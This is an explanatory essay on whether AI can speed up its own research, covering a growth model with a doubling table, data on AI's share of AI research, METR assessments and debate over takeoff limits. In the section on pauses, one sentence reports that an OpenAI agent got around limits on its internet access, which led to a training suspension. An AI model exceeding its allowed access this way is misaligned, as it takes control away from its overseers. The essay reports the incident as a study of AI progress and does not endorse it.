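A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, training a model of given ability takes half as much compute. R is research effort, which includes people, experiments and AI systems. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. With λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, but λ may be lower because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

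g_A = R^λ · A^(−β)

If β is positive and effort stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. Economists generally find this pattern. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in a well-known study cited in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), found that research effort had risen and research productivity had fallen across a range of industries, products and firms. Those industries progressed because they kept adding researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can even accelerate under these conditions if more people working in parallel and better ways of sharing what they learn outweigh the growing difficulty.

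AI changes the equation because better algorithms make better models, which then add to the research effort. Suppose that R grows as A^k while the number of people and the amount of compute stay the same. The growth rate becomes

g_A = A^(λk − β)

It rises over time if λk is greater than β, or equivalently if

(λ/β) · k > 1

The fraction λ/β is the return to research, and k is the strength of the feedback from better algorithms to more research. With λ and β set to 1, the table shows how long each doubling of A takes if the first takes a year.

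| Doubling | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second | 1.4 years | 1 year | 8.5 months |
| Third | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Fifth | 4 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| Tenth | 23 years | 1 year | 16 days |

With k = 0.5, progress slows down even though AI is helping. With k = 1, growth is exactly exponential, as in Kurzweil's basic model of computing. With k = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings takes less than three and a half years in total. Some people call this an intelligence explosion. A small change in k is enough to move from one case to another, so how much AI contributes to its own improvement matters more than whether it contributes at all.

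### What AI contributes to AI research

Anthropic has published the most figures on its own use of AI. Its *When AI builds itself* describes how staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's report, Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the first version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each person produces about eight times as much code as before.

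Research speeds up less than code output does. If researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI makes that half eight times as fast, their work overall is only 1.8 times as fast. Amdahl's law applies here to researchers' time, as it does to processor cores. Some of the extra code may also have little value. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in spring 2026, estimates that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

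Anthropic has also tried to measure research more directly. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of the rise is real. Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't measure how fast research was going, because the tasks Claude leads may be the ones that matter least.

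The value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That trend will have to end soon, because if spending on agents starts at 1% of a research budget, doubling every month would take it past the entire budget in seven months.

AI agents working without help have so far contributed little on a well-defined research problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up an already highly optimised version, but they found only small improvements.

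That was a hard starting point, because people had already taken the easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it may pick many apples at first and then very few. An early burst of improvements from AI agents is therefore weak evidence that the improvements will continue.

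### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use estimates in the growth equation to ask whether better AI could keep progress accelerating without more people or compute. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return to research, λ/β, about 1. They estimate that models gain 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Progress would therefore keep accelerating on its own if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

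They then estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably even lower. They also think the gain per point is rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

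The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. The index fits their threefold estimate better. With compute growing fourfold a year, threefold algorithmic progress implies a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the 15 that Epoch AI observed until recently, while tenfold progress implies 24. Still, their conclusion is fairly weak because changing this one input could reverse it.

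Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. Each gain in algorithms raises research effort, which brings a further gain s times as large, where s is (λ/β) · k. The total gain is 1 + s + s² + … times the first, which equals 1/(1 − s) when s is less than 1. At 9% a point, s is a little under 0.6, and algorithmic progress eventually becomes about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, models as a whole then improve about 1.6 times as fast, or about 1.2 times as fast if AI has only doubled productivity.

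The latest outside evidence points to an acceleration of this kind. Globaia reports that METR examined Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on tasks with clear instructions as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered 1.3 or 3 times plausible. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up in October to AI, mostly AI that helped researchers rather than working alone, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's range includes that result, and the two assessments cover different periods.

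Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In September 2026 he asked where the "intelligence explosion" was and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures show its agents' success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks doubling between March and October, which counts against that reading. His criticism of reliability holds up better, since somebody still needs to check the work of an agent that fails more than half the time. The need for checking limits how much research effort a better model adds, which is the quantity Cunningham and colleagues had the most trouble measuring.

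Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that they can think of many reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and compute, but do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. They "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities", which seems reasonable given such poor data. In an August 2025 survey cited in the full paper, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute, which combines compute and algorithms, would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

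### Where an acceleration would end

In the k = 1.5 column of the table, A becomes infinite within three and a half years. No real quantity can do that, so the acceleration has to end, with k falling below the threshold at some point. Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways this could happen.

Some algorithms have a low ceiling. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, no researcher, human or AI, can make it more than twice as fast. Other improvements run into a part of the work that AI can't help with. If training depends on two processes whose costs add up, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, total efficiency follows

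1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two start out equal and AI can improve only the second, total efficiency can no more than double, even if AI makes the second process free. AI progress would then speed up for a while and stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Limited compute can have the same effect, because some of the best algorithms help only in very large training runs. If better algorithms arrived suddenly, they would be of limited use until companies had built more data centres.

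Acceleration might also be limited to certain abilities. AI could become much better at optimising code and at mathematics, which is all that the feedback requires, without improving as fast at work that is hard to check. Coding ability would then accelerate while the effect on most of the economy remained modest.

None of this shows how high the ceiling is. A forest fire also feeds on itself and must end when it runs out of trees, but how much it burns depends on the size of the forest. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the ceiling for AI is close to human ability, at roughly the level of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows. Its main reason is that AI learns from human knowledge. After absorbing that, AI would have to make its own discoveries through experiments, which take time.

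The author confuses how fast AI can improve with how capable it can become. Slow experiments would delay AI's progress beyond human knowledge but wouldn't prevent it, just as they haven't stopped human science. The author notes that programs for Go and chess learned by playing against themselves, but argues that nobody can simulate the rest of the world so accurately. Those programs became far better than any person because a computer can check who won. The difficulty of simulating the world is a good reason to expect faster progress in mathematics than in medicine, but not to expect AI to stop at human level in either.

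One reader who replied to the post also expected a sigmoid, but one that levels off "at far stronger than human level". Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, far more slowly than computer circuits switch, and the human brain has to fit through the birth canal. These facts make it unlikely that human ability is close to the physical maximum, but they don't show that present methods can get much beyond human ability. The author and the reader disagree only about K, the curve's upper limit, which can't be determined just from knowing that the curve is a sigmoid.

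### Deliberate pauses

AI companies can also choose to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, it suspended all other training of its most capable models that involved tools, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Pauses this short hardly affect a long-run trend. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause leaves them about 8% lower than they would have been, and growth can then continue at the old rate. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but Epoch AI was publishing tests of GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. A pause of several years would matter more, particularly if competitors took part, because investors might lose interest and skilled staff might leave.

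Local opposition may have a more lasting effect because it reduces the supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Economist report that protests led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than an eighth of what the four large firms planned to invest in 2026 alone.
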